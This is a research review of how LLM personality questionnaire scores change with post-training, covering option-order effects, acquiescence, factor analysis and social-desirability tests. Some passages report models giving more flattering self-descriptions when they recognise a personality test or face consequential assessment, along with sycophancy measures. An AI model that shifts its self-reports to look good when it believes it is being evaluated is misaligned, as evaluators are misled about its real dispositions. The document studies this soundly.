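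The order of the answer options matters a great deal for some models. Lee and colleagues reversed the options for eight post-trained models and found an inconsistency of 62.0% on the BFI and 66.5% on the SD3, compared with 33.5% and 28.2% on TRAIT's scenarios. These were mostly small models from 2024 or earlier. A before-and-after comparison of similar models would be hard to trust if it used only one version of the scale. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* had already found that the order and labels of the options strongly affected how models answered a US census survey.

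Averaging over both directions, as Song and colleagues do for their matched pairs, is also a fair way to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Any shift that remains after averaging can't come from a simple preference for one number or for the last option listed.

Changing the order of the items leaves the scale alone but changes which statements the model has seen when it answers. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, introduced a test suite called PERSIST and ran it on 25 open-weight models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. They put the BFI and SD3 items into 250 random orders and set the temperature to 0, which removes the randomness of sampling. The answers still varied, and even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scales.

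A trait score that averages nine items varies less than each item does, provided the items don't all move together. If each item had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the items varied independently, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.1. A before-and-after difference of a whole point would be much too large for that variation to explain, but a difference of 0.2 measured with a single item order might not be.

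Larger models gave more consistent answers in these tests. They also scored higher on agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and lower on neuroticism and the dark traits, with averages that moved outside the range typical of people. Size and post-training therefore push the scores in a similar direction, so comparing a small base model with a large assistant would mix the two effects.

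Tosato and colleagues also gave the models personas. Answers varied less with a Buddhist monk persona than with the default assistant, but more with a persona with schizophrenia, so fixing the character in the prompt does not always make the answers more consistent. A model that answers erratically while playing someone with disordered thinking may be following its description well. The character-fixing experiment therefore needs descriptions of people who would answer a form carefully. It also needs base models, which PERSIST does not include.

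When models reasoned step by step before answering, their ratings varied more between runs, because they wrote different justifications and followed them to different ratings. Yet in most models of the GPT-OSS and Qwen-3 families, reasoning also raised the probability that the model gave to the answer it settled on. A researcher who looked only at token probabilities would therefore conclude that reasoning made these models steadier, and would miss the greater variation between runs.

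### Comparing the two keyings

Averaging a model's answers over both directions of the scale cancels a preference for a number, but not a preference for agreeing. To detect a preference for agreeing, researchers have to compare positively and negatively keyed items. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models often agreed with both an item and its opposite, for example that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

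Let $\bar P$ be the average answer to a trait's positively keyed items and $\bar N$ the average answer to its negatively keyed items, before any reversal. If $T$ is the trait score on the 1-to-5 scale and $a$ is acquiescence, then $\bar P = T + a$ and $\bar N = (6 - T) + a$. Subtracting one equation from the other isolates the trait, and adding them isolates acquiescence:

$$T = 3+\frac{\bar P-\bar N}{2}\qquad\qquad a=\frac{\bar P+\bar N}{2}-3$$

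Suppose a post-trained model averages 4.5 on the positive items and 3.9 on the negative ones. Its trait score is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3, and its acquiescence is 4.2 − 3 = 1.2. The model agrees with the negative items nearly as strongly as with the positive ones, so its trait score is barely above the midpoint, even though the 4.5 alone would suggest a strong endorsement of the trait.

Now suppose that its base model averaged 3.4 on the positive items and 3.2 on the negative ones, which gives a trait score of 3.1 and acquiescence of 0.3. On a balanced scale, post-training raised the score by 0.2. But on the BFI-44's openness scale, where eight of the ten items are positive, the same answers would give 3.28 before and 4.02 after, and acquiescence would account for 0.54 of the 0.74 rise. This calculation is quick with the item-level answers, and for openness it can change the conclusion.

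Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied the same algebra to 56 post-trained models and 20,993 people. They used a 300-item Big Five inventory with nearly balanced keying and gave each model every item in a fresh conversation. They correlated $\bar P$ with $\bar N$ across respondents. The correlation will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high $\bar P$ will have a low $\bar N$, and positive if they differ mainly in how readily they agree.

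Across the five traits, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. When noise is negligible, a correlation of $\rho$ means that response bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance between respondents. For neuroticism, the correlations were −0.82 for people and +0.68 for models, so response bias accounts for 9% and 84% of the variance, respectively. Across all five traits, its share was 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models.

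Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items, and leaving them out lowered the correlations but did not change their sign. Commercial models were less biased than open-weight ones, though the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still shifted substantially depending on which keying Meyer and colleagues used. Model size made little difference among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

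Bias explains 81 to 90% of the differences between post-trained models, but it may explain a different share of the change from before to after post-training. If post-training raised every model's agreeableness by exactly one point, the models would differ from one another as much as before, and the rise would not affect the percentages. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models and say that future work should. They do report that their models cluster near the midpoint on the trait estimate, which fits poorly with a large rise in every model. But about half of their open-weight models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and Tosato and colleagues found the more extreme scores in larger models.

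Some models were also biased toward agreement and others toward disagreement. A bias whose direction varies between models would tend to average out over several matched pairs, so it is unlikely to explain a shift that the pairs share. Meyer and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the bias is not ordinary acquiescence instilled by post-training.

The algebra has no term for social desirability. Comparing answers to positively and negatively keyed items removes the effect of a tendency to agree, but it can't separate the trait from a tendency to give answers that look good. A model that describes itself too favorably will therefore pass this check.

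Studies outside personality testing don't show a general turn toward agreement after post-training either. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions and generally did not find the biases that people show. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models less sensitive to wording changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that should not matter. But only 176 of the questions concerned acquiescence, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* calls too few for a proper test. That paper used 37,975 variations of its own and found a lean toward "no" in English. Its questions were about classifying legal texts, so the result may not carry over to statements about oneself.

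*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that some current models lean heavily toward "yes" and others toward "no", including models that reason before answering. It also cites a remedy from earlier work, which is to give the model an input with no content and see how it answers. For an inventory, the researcher could replace the statement with a meaningless string and ask for a rating from 1 to 5. If the post-trained model still answers 4 and the base model answers 3, that difference can't be due to traits such as kindness or worry.

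Reversing the scale for the whole questionnaire doesn't remove this bias. The bias then favors the other end of the scale, but it still pulls every item in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues tried this, along with other ways of presenting the items and reading the answers, and the pattern held in all ten conditions. They suggest reversing the scale on only half of the items, which could separate trait from bias without requiring new negative items. Nobody had tested this when they wrote.

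### Paraphrases and answers without a scale

A paraphrase changes an item's wording but keeps its trait, its keying and roughly its desirability. It can reveal that a model has memorised answers to the published items or reacts to one particular word. Lee and colleagues found that the eight models changed 22.9% of their BFI answers when the items were paraphrased, far less than when the options were reversed. The models were no more consistent on TRAIT's Big Five questions, where they changed 24.5% of their answers, but they changed only 16.8% on its dark-trait questions, compared with 27.3% on the SD3. Longer scenarios therefore make models less sensitive to wording for only some traits.

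PERSIST included 100 paraphrases of each item. Paraphrasing made the answers more variable than reordering alone in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but made no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones. Larger models may have learned the original items better, so a paraphrase removes a familiar cue. They may also respond to small differences in meaning that do not affect smaller models, in which case some of the extra variation would be appropriate. PERSIST also tested replacements for items that presuppose a human life, such as "Focuses on negative aspects" for "Is depressed, blue", and the answers were just as unstable.

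Surviving a paraphrase is weak evidence for a character, because the reworded item still makes it obvious which answer sounds better.

Removing the rating scale is a stricter test of whether the answer format explains the change, because a habit of answering scales in a certain way can't affect answers given without one. But many models don't answer in free text. When Lee and colleagues let the eight models reply freely, the refusal rate was 53.9% on the BFI but only 3.1% on TRAIT. A free-text BFI score may therefore rest on about half the items, and probably not a random half. When the BFI was offered as multiple choice, the refusal rate was still 30.8%.

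TRAIT is thus the most useful comparison of this kind, even though its models are old. In its scenarios, post-training raised agreeableness and conscientiousness and lowered all three dark traits. It also lowered extraversion and openness, although openness did not fall in Han and colleagues' questionnaires. Lee and colleagues do not highlight a change in neuroticism.

The rise in agreeableness therefore appears in two very different formats, as the character reading predicts, but the rise in openness appears only in the questionnaire. Item keying may be part of the reason, since it makes openness the BFI-44 trait most exposed to acquiescence, and the scenarios contain no statements to agree or disagree with. However, the two tests were also run on different models, and openness in a scenario often means recommending the adventurous option to a user, which a cautious assistant may avoid for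 other reasons. Running both tests on the same matched pairs would show which explanation is right.

TRAIT also shows that an average score can hide variation between situations. Each of its personality descriptions comes with five scenarios, so a model could pick the high-trait reply zero to five times. For agreeableness, the models split their choices three to two on 51.9% of the descriptions and chose the same way in all five scenarios on only 11.7%. Five tosses of a fair coin would give 62.5% and 6.25%. For narcissism, the choices agreed in all five scenarios on 61.2% of the descriptions. A model can therefore have a precise agreeableness score, averaged over a thousand questions, that poorly predicts its next reply, because its choice in any one situation depends mostly on the situation. Lee and colleagues note that people also behave differently in different situations, so this variation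 doesn't rule out a character.

### Whether the items still form traits

Psychologists group questionnaire items into traits because people who agree with one item in a group tend to agree with the others. The standard check is factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations between items. If a model's answers had the same dimensions as people's, its scores would be easier to interpret as traits.

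Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave two questionnaires to 365 people and collected around 400 responses from each of three GPT models, at temperatures between 0 and 1. One questionnaire measures six broad traits with 60 items, and the other measures dark traits with 42. On the six-trait questionnaire, the expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the analysis produced correlations between factors above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it reached no solution. On the dark-trait questionnaire, the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had too little common structure to justify running the analysis.

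The analysis had to leave out GPT-4 Turbo because the model's answers to some items never varied.

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that human questionnaires do not validly measure similar traits in these models and that the traits may not exist in them. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. Factor analysis needs respondents who differ. If one very consistent person filled in the form 400 times, the answers would differ only through slips and moods, and we would not expect factor analysis to find an extraversion factor. If post-training gives a model a character, 400 responses from that model are much like this person's. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a model corresponds to a population or to an individual, and they assume for their study that it is a population. That assumption suits a base model better than an assistant, so it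 would be interesting to see whether the human factor structure is clearer before post-training than after it.

Comparing many models avoids this problem because each model counts as one respondent. Zierahn and colleagues compared their 244 models but didn't recover the five factors. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Either a shared assistant character or a shared tendency to give answers that look good could produce both results. Neither result supports the claim that one assistant is more conscientious than another.

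High internal consistency cannot replace this kind of analysis. Meyer and colleagues measured how strongly the items of 29 personality and risk instruments correlated across their 56 models. On instruments with few or no negatively keyed items, Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the correlations fell to about zero. The share of negatively keyed items predicted the average correlation much better in models (r = −0.95) than in people (r = −0.41). If post-training appears to make a model's answers more coherent on a questionnaire of mostly positively keyed items, the model may just be leaning more toward one end of the scale.

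### How much a format habit can explain

A format habit could explain most of the drop in variability. Always choosing 4 would be enough to cause it, and so would learning to give a valid answer every time. A format habit could also explain many of the differences between post-trained models and much of a rise in openness on the BFI-44, where each extra point of acquiescence adds 0.6 to the openness score.

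Acquiescence affects agreeableness much less, because five of its items are positive and four are negative. A point of acquiescence adds only 0.11 to the score, so raising the score by half a point would take 4.5 points of acquiescence, more than the scale's four-point range. Acquiescence would also push neuroticism up, not down. Nor would it produce the stronger correlations that Han and colleagues found, in which neuroticism ran opposite to the other traits, as it does in people.

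That leaves the weaker version of the answer-format explanation, in which post-training only teaches the model to use the scale properly. Suppose a base model answers almost at random and scores 3.2 on agreeableness, 3.1 on openness and 2.9 on neuroticism. Post-training could then move every score five times as far from the midpoint of 3, to 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5. That would reproduce the whole pattern without changing which way the model leaned on any trait.

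If this version is right, the post-trained profile should be the base profile stretched away from 3, so a trait that started exactly at 3 should not move and no trait should cross from one side to the other. The before-and-after scores are enough to test this. A researcher can also try to produce the stretch without post-training, by showing the base model a series of completed ratings on neutral subjects, such as whether statements about the weather are accurate, before each item. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* found that completed answers in the prompt do concentrate a model's probability on valid options. If the base model's scores then spread out to match the post-trained ones, post-training mainly taught the model to use the scale. If they stay near the midpoint while its answers become valid and steady, post-training changed which answers the model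 favours, but this test does not show whether it favours them because they describe the assistant or because they sound good.

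## Testing for socially desirable self-presentation

A considerate assistant would agree that it is considerate, and so would an assistant that only gives answers that look good. This is the main objection to treating a post-trained model's high scores as flattery. A researcher can get around it by changing how much a good impression matters while keeping the model the same. The model has the same traits in both conditions, so they can't easily explain any difference in its answers.

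In the toy equation, the score on ordinary agreeableness items is $3+\theta+\delta$, where $\theta$ is the trait and $\delta$ the weight on looking good. If one condition is more obviously an assessment than the other, the scores differ by

$$S_{\text{obvious}}-S_{\text{subtle}}=\delta_{\text{obvious}}-\delta_{\text{subtle}}$$

Comparing the two conditions cancels out the trait level, but it also cancels out any self-flattery they share. The score in the subtler condition may therefore still include some self-flattery.

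### Making the assessment more obvious

A single questionnaire item looks less like a personality test than twenty of them in a row. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, split a 100-item Big Five inventory into batches, started a new conversation for each batch, and varied the batch size from 1 to 20 items. GPT-4 changed as follows over 30 trials:

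| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 88th percentile. All five traits, including conscientiousness, moved in the desirable direction, as the self-presentation reading predicts.

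These figures also count against the idea that the larger batches only led GPT-4 to use more of the scale. In that case, extraversion, which started exactly at the midpoint, would have stayed there, and agreeableness, which started furthest from it, would have moved the most. Instead, they moved by almost the same amount, 0.73 and 0.77 points, which fits a constant shift toward the desirable end of the scale better.

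Acquiescence doesn't explain the shift well either. The average shift was 0.81 points on the standard inventory, which mixes positively and negatively keyed items. It was 0.76 when Salecha and colleagues worded every item so that agreeing raised the trait score, and 0.38 when agreeing lowered it. If a growing tendency to agree had caused the difference between the two rewordings, the shift on the standard inventory should have fallen between them, but it was slightly above both. Negated statements seem to weaken the effect for some other reason, perhaps because they make the socially desirable answer less obvious. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

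Some evidence suggests that the models' answers shifted because the models could identify the questions as a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The two models that were worse at identifying the survey also shifted their answers less than GPT-4 and Llama 3 did. More directly, telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once, even when the prompt contained only one item.

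This second result matters because presenting items in a batch does more than let the model know it is taking a test. A model that sees twenty items together can answer them all as one person, whereas twenty separate prompts may produce twenty slightly different respondents whose answers average out near the midpoint. The character reading could then explain the shift as the model answering more consistently as the Assistant. This can't be the whole explanation, because naming the survey produces a similar shift without any other items. A useful control would surround one personality item with nineteen ratings of something neutral, such as descriptions of the weather. If the answer to the personality item still moved toward the desirable end, the cause would be the length of the batch rather than the model recognising a test.

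The effect varied a lot between models. Increasing the number of items from one to ten moved scores by 1.06 human standard deviations in GPT-4 and 0.98 in Llama 3, but by 0.62 in Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 in GPT-3.5, 0.37 in the older text-davinci-002, 0.36 in PaLM 2, 0.29 in Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 in Llama 2. Salecha and colleagues note that larger and more recent models shifted more. Size can't be the only reason, since the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models both had 70 billion parameters. Those two models differed in both post-training and pre-training data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to post-training alone.

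All eight models had already gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether post-training caused the effect. The models are also several generations old. The newer experiments below change the pressure on the model in other ways, so they support the general finding but don't show how large the batch effect would be today.

Anyone comparing scores from before and after post-training needs to know how many items each prompt contained. A post-trained model given the whole questionnaire in one prompt could look more than a standard deviation "better" than the same model given one item at a time, so a comparison that used different numbers of items per prompt for the base and post-trained models would be useless.

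### Changing who will read the answers

Researchers can also keep the questions the same and change what they tell the model about how its answers will be used. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* did this with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3, which answered about 1,000 of the TRAIT scenarios for each of the three dark traits. The baseline prompt included a promise that the answers were private and that nobody would judge or share them. Two other prompts described an assessment with consequences, but didn't ask the model to make a good impression. In one, the answers would help decide who got a job at a psychological treatment centre. In the other, a court would use them to judge someone's readiness for looser custody and a return to society.

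Most models chose fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic replies when the answers had consequences, and the drop was larger and more consistent in the job condition than in the court condition. All seven models also chose fewer psychopathic replies in the job condition, though some had rarely chosen them to begin with. In the court condition, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 chose them more often. A habit of answering rating scales can't explain these changes, because the scenarios offer four possible replies and no rating scale.

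It is less clear that the audience caused these differences. The prompts with consequences also describe a person, such as a job applicant or someone in custody, and the model may answer as that person would. A treatment centre might also call for a more caring reply, whoever is reading. A promise of privacy may encourage the model to write the sort of thing people say in confidence, so it isn't a neutral baseline. A cleaner test would keep the role and purpose the same and change only a sentence about who will see the answers, with a third version that omits it.

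Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used much more tightly matched prompts. They tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias spread over 200 management scenarios. Each test consists of two versions of a decision that differ in at least one deliberate respect. The model reasons freely about each version and then picks an option. If the chosen options are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the usual form of the score is

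$$m=\frac{k\,(a_1-a_2)}{\max(a_1,a_2)}$$

where $k$ is +1 or −1 depending on the order of the options. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that chooses at random averages about zero.

GPT-4o scored 0.09 on social desirability bias and 0.60 on anchoring, the tendency to be influenced by an arbitrary number in the question. It would score about 0.09 if its choice moved between 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale in half of the tests and didn't move in the rest. So the tendency to give socially approved answers looks weak here, and it may be weaker in managerial decisions than in self-descriptions. But the score isn't comparable with a shift in standard deviations on a personality inventory, and shifts in opposite directions can also average out to near zero.

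### Pairing statements that look equally good

A researcher can also leave the pressure to give socially desirable answers in place but remove the obviously better answer. Okada and colleagues developed paired statements for this purpose, and what the results can show depends on how the pairs are constructed.

The researchers began with 98 statements from a public Big Five item pool. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement 30 times, from 1 to 9, for how desirable the characteristic is in an adult. The mean of these 60 ratings was the statement's desirability score. The two models' averages correlated at 0.993. To check whether the ratings reflected human opinion, the researchers had the same models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95.

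An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs. Both statements in a pair had to measure different traits, no statement could appear twice, each trait had to appear 12 times and each combination of two traits three times. Subject to these rules and some limits on keying, the program made the largest desirability gap in any pair as small as possible, and then minimised the sum of the squared gaps. The largest gap was 0.18 points on the 9-point scale and the average was 0.03. Here are four of the pairs:

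| Left statement | Desirability | Right statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeable) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (not neurotic) | 9.00 |
| Am the life of the party (extraverted) | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy (open) | 6.45 |
| Keep in the background (not extraverted) | 4.70 | Do not like poetry (not open) | 4.63 |
| Cut others to pieces (not agreeable) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (neurotic) | 1.02 |

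The respondent rates from 1 to 7 which statement is the more accurate description, with 4 meaning that they are about equal.

Turning these comparisons into trait scores takes some care. If each answer simply gave points to one trait at the expense of another, every respondent would end up with the same total, and nobody could score high on everything. Okada and colleagues used a Thurstonian item response model, which assumes that each statement fits the respondent to some degree $\mu$. This fit is the respondent's trait level multiplied by a number for how strongly the statement reflects the trait, with the sign reversed for negatively keyed statements. The answer depends on the difference between the right and left statements:

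$$\eta=\frac{\mu_R-\mu_L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A larger $\eta$ makes answers toward the right end of the scale more likely. The software estimates the trait levels that best account for all 30 answers together.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, completed the inventory as 50 invented people, each described as having a known level of each trait. The models answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. They also rated the same 60 statements one at a time.

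With single statements, the second instruction shifted all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant, although some models still shifted noticeably. The models' answers to the pairs still reflected the invented people's profiles fairly well. For most models, the correlation between assigned and estimated trait levels was at least 0.50 with the pairs, though it was often higher with single statements. The lower correlations may come partly from having half as many answers, 30 instead of 60.

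Matched pairs remove most of the distortion that models produce on request and keep much of the information about a known profile. Okada and colleagues used invented people because there is no known profile to check a model's default answers against. Without one, a format that merely pushed every answer toward the middle would also appear to reduce faking. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how the assistant answers as itself.

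A matched pair can't register an equal rise in both of its traits, and the list of pairs shows that this limit applies to the whole inventory. In every one of the 30 pairs, both statements point toward the desirable end of their traits or both point away from it. If post-training moves all five traits in the desirable direction by the same amount $c$, then on a flattering pair $\eta$ changes only by

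$$\Delta\eta=\frac{(a_R-a_L)\,c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $a_R$ and $a_L$ are the strengths with which the two statements reflect their traits. If the strengths are equal, nothing changes. An assistant that respects others and stays calm would rate the first pair in the table 4, and so would one that does neither.

For the same reason, a general attempt to look good has little effect on the inventory's scores. A difference between scores before and after post-training would be more informative if it remained on the matched pairs than if it disappeared. If post-training made a model choose agreeable statements more often over equally attractive open ones, desirability would be a poor explanation for the change.

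Better statements would help with only some traits. Of the twelve agreeableness statements in the final inventory, the agreeable ones all have a desirability of 6.63 or higher and the disagreeable ones all have 3.23 or lower. Extraversion has statements close to neutral, such as "Don't talk a lot" at 4.98. So a researcher could test fairly directly whether post-training makes a model more outgoing, but testing whether it makes a model kinder will be much harder.

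### Asking for a false impression

Telling the model to distort its answers is the most direct manipulation, but it is the least informative about how the model behaves without such instructions. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* added explicit instructions after prompts that only hinted that dark traits would be an advantage had modest effects. One prompt told the model to project a ruthless profile for a senior job restructuring an organisation. In most of the seven models, the share of Machiavellian and narcissistic replies rose by more than 70 percentage points. Another prompt told the model to simulate severe psychological impairment for a court, which produced smaller but substantial increases. GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to between 37.4% and 61.1% of the items, mainly in the court condition, so its scores there are based on an incomplete set of replies.

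These results show that the models can identify which replies express the traits and will choose them on request. A helpful assistant normally follows an instruction to sound ruthless, and a model with a stable, honest default character could do so just as well as one that always tailors its answers to its audience.

The shift can even be larger in the model whose ordinary answers are less flattering. Two models might both put a weight of 1.0 on looking good when told to, while the first normally puts no weight on it and the second normally puts a weight of 0.9. The instruction would then move the first model's agreeableness score by a full point and the second's by only 0.1. A large response to an instruction to look good is therefore weak evidence that the ordinary answers were less flattering than they could be.

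Similarly, the drop in Machiavellian replies when a job was at stake shows that the models' "private" answers were not already as favorable as they could be. The psychopathy results are harder to interpret because most models chose almost no psychopathic replies even in private. The assistant could have no such tendencies, or it could never admit to them. More pressure to look good can't show which is true, because the scores have almost no room to fall.

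### What separates one model's answers from another's

If social desirability shapes questionnaire answers generally, its effects should appear across many inventories, not only in the Big Five. Plisiecki and colleagues looked for such patterns without varying the pressure on models to give desirable answers. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, anxiety, empathy, values, religious attitudes, inner speech and other topics. Each model answered one item per request and was not told who the respondent was supposed to be.

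The researchers first reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, using a weighted sum of its items that captures a main way in which the models' answers differ. This kept long questionnaires from dominating the analysis. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combination of the 45 scores along which the models vary most. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Of the 45 scores, 32 had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the first component. One of the strongest correlations, 0.91, was for the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which psychologists use to detect flattering self-descriptions.

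Three psychology students, who saw none of the models' answers, rated the items on the six properties used to interpret the component. The researchers entered all six properties into one regression, so each coefficient describes the effect of one property with the other five held constant. The coefficient was $\beta=0.233$ (95% interval 0.054 to 0.413) for inner-life content, meaning how far an item concerns feelings or experience, and $\beta=-0.406$ (−0.653 to −0.159) for social desirability. The intervals for the other four properties, including how pleasant the described state would be, included zero.

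The coefficients have opposite signs, with claims of inner life at the high end of the component and desirable answers at the low end. Both are in standard deviations, so their sizes can be compared, and desirability had the larger association. However, the regression was exploratory, and the intervals are not adjusted for the number of tests.

The six properties together explained 22.1% of the variance between items, while the 47.1% is a share of the differences between models across questionnaires. The two figures therefore can't be combined to estimate how much of the difference between models desirability accounts for. Some of the unexplained variation between items may be noise.

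A second experiment supports the inner-life part of the interpretation. When the prompt told the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between their answers was about 61% lower than under the neutral prompt. The drop was especially large for some items about imagination, inner speech and empathy. On one item, about almost feeling the pain of an unhappy friend, the models' answers varied 13 times as much without an assigned identity as when they answered as a typical human. The models seem to agree fairly well on what people feel but not on whether to claim such feelings themselves. A score that gave more weight to these items correlated with the component at 0.864, partly because both scores use the same neutral answers.

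This complicates the objection about the agreeable character. A warm person would endorse both statements that make them look good and statements about feeling for others, but the two kinds load in opposite directions on the component. A simple version of the character reading, in which some models just play a nicer human being than others, doesn't predict that. The result would fit a character who is kind and knows that it is an AI, or training that separately rewards pleasant answers and discourages claims to have feelings.

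It remains a hypothesis that post-training produced the component, because all 50 models are assistants, with no base model for comparison. Models from the same company can differ greatly. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, a gap nearly two thirds as large as the full range across the 50 models. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on open models with saved checkpoints from different stages of training, which would show when the component appears.

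In the meantime, the ratings can help examine an individual before-and-after score. Agreeableness items vary in how much they concern feelings. "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" describes an inner state, while an item about lending a hand describes an action, though both look good. If post-training raises the answers to items about actions but lowers or barely changes those about feelings, the total score mixes two changes, and a word like "agreeable" describes neither of them well.

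### An agreeable character and a hidden profile

The experiments that change the pressure on one model largely escape the objection about an agreeable character, because nobody becomes kinder when nineteen more items appear in the prompt. The correlations with desirability don't escape it, since a kind model would produce them too. Matched pairs escape it only for differences between traits. And none of these experiments includes a model before post-training, so the next step is to combine a change in pressure with a before-and-after comparison. With invented agreeableness scores, it could look like this:

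| | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Post-trained model | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Rise after post-training | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Post-training raises the score by 1.1 points when the prompt makes clear that the model is taking a personality test, and by 0.4 when the prompt contains only one item. A lasting increase in kindness should raise the score equally in both conditions, so it can't account for the extra 0.7. The weather control would still be needed to rule out prompt length as the cause of that extra rise. The remaining 0.4 could be character, or it could be flattery that a single item is enough to trigger.

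Researchers can lower the pressure on a model to present itself well by giving it single items, promising privacy or rewriting items to hide what they measure. But each of these is just another prompt, and the model may respond differently to each one, so the score under the least pressure isn't necessarily its real profile.

When GPT-4 answered items one at a time, all its trait scores except agreeableness were within about 0.3 of the midpoint of 3. This profile was flatter than the one it gave when items came in batches, but it wasn't reversed. A model can score near 3 because it describes itself as moderate, because it picks 3 when a statement hardly applies to a computer program, or because it answers 5 in some conversations and 1 in others. Only the last explanation would fit the claim that desirable answers hide variability carried over from the base model, and an average can't distinguish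 it from the other two.

If self-presentation hides variability, then lowering the pressure to give socially desirable answers should make a model's repeated answers to the same item spread out, as well as shift their average. A model that averages 4.8 out of 5 has little room to vary, so the fairest comparison would use items on which the model's average stays well inside the scale under both kinds of prompt. It would also include the base model, to see whether its answers spread out in the same way. Even then, the result would cover only how the model describes itself, while the variability that matters to users is in what it does.

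## Comparing questionnaire answers with conduct

A model can describe itself as considerate in a questionnaire and still be curt with users. If post-training gives a model a character, it should change the model's conduct as well as its questionnaire scores. Several research groups have compared models' answers with their conduct, and the two usually match poorly. But most of these groups tested only post-trained models, so their results show how accurately assistants describe themselves rather than what post-training changed.

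### What a fair comparison needs

The questionnaire and the behavioral tasks have to measure the same trait. To check an agreeableness score, a researcher needs evidence that agreeable respondents perform the observed acts more often than others. The tasks should also resemble ordinary requests rather than tests.

One act is a poor guide to a trait, since the situation affects it too. Suppose a trait score has a correlation of $r$ with each act, and any two acts have a correlation of $c$ with each other. The score's correlation with the average of $n$ acts is then

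$$R_n=\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)c}}$$

With invented values of $r=0.2$ and $c=0.1$, the correlation is 0.20 for one act, 0.46 for the average of ten and 0.58 for the average of fifty. The same questionnaire would look almost useless in a study of one act per respondent and fairly good in a study of fifty. But the acts have to come from different situations. Running one prompt fifty times measures precisely how the model behaves in that situation but provides very little information about any other.

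A low correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its conduct counts against its self-description only if the correlation is higher for people on the same tasks. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people's choices in written scenarios often have only small to moderate correlations with their answers to personality questionnaires. It suggests that the scenarios may test whether respondents know when a trait is useful, rather than how much of the trait they have. A model could likewise know that a situation calls for assertiveness without being assertive in general.

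### Risk, bias, honesty and sycophancy

Han and colleagues adapted four kinds of psychological task for 12 post-trained models. In the risk task, the model is told that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, then chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. In the bias task, it matches names from two social groups with favourable and unfavourable words. In the honesty task, it answers factual questions, half of them about invented entities, and states its confidence twice, once with its answer and once on review. The researchers measure how well the model's confidence fits its accuracy and how well the two confidence ratings agree. In the sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion and may change its answer.

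The expected directions of the links between traits and tasks came from human research, for example that extraverts take more risks and that people with good self-regulation stereotype less. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, where chance would give 50%.

If scores and conduct were unrelated, about 5% of the links would reach the usual significance threshold by chance, but 24% did. Unless the tests understate the noise, the models' answers had some relationship to their conduct, though not the one the trait names suggest. A score labelled "agreeableness" may predict something about a model without predicting agreeable behaviour.

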